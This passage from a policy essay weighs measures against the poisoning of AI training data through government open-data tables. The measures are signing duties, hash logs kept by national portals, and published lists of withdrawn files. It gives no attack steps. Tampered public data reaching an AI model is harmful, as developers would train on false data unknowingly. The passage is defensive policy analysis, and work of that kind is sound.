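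Heavy duties might also lead agencies to publish less. A small town with no security staff could take its tables offline rather than risk signing something false. Developers would then turn to older copies or private sources, which might be less reliable. A national portal could reduce this risk by logging hashes for the town.

EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, writing that late technical standards had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. A signing law could run into the same problem if it took effect before agencies had agreed on how to put a table into standard form. But waiting also has a drawback, since developers cannot get signatures for data they have already used.

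Sceptics can also point out that there is no confirmed case of an AI model poisoned through government data. This is a good reason to avoid expensive rules, but a weaker argument against automatic logs, which would also help agencies find honest mistakes. It is a stronger argument against requiring agencies to certify that their data is free of poison. No available test could support that promise, and agencies might respond with paperwork instead of better checks.

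A duty to warn developers would create little work for an agency in most years, because it would have to act only after finding tampering. But open data usually requires no registration, so the agency does not know who has a copy. Making everyone register would discourage legitimate users and still miss those who got the data from a mirror. The agency could instead publish a list of withdrawn files and their hashes, which developers' software could check before each training run. Investigators might sometimes ask the agency to delay a warning to avoid alerting the intruder. A law would need to limit the delay, because developers might be training on the false data in the meantime.
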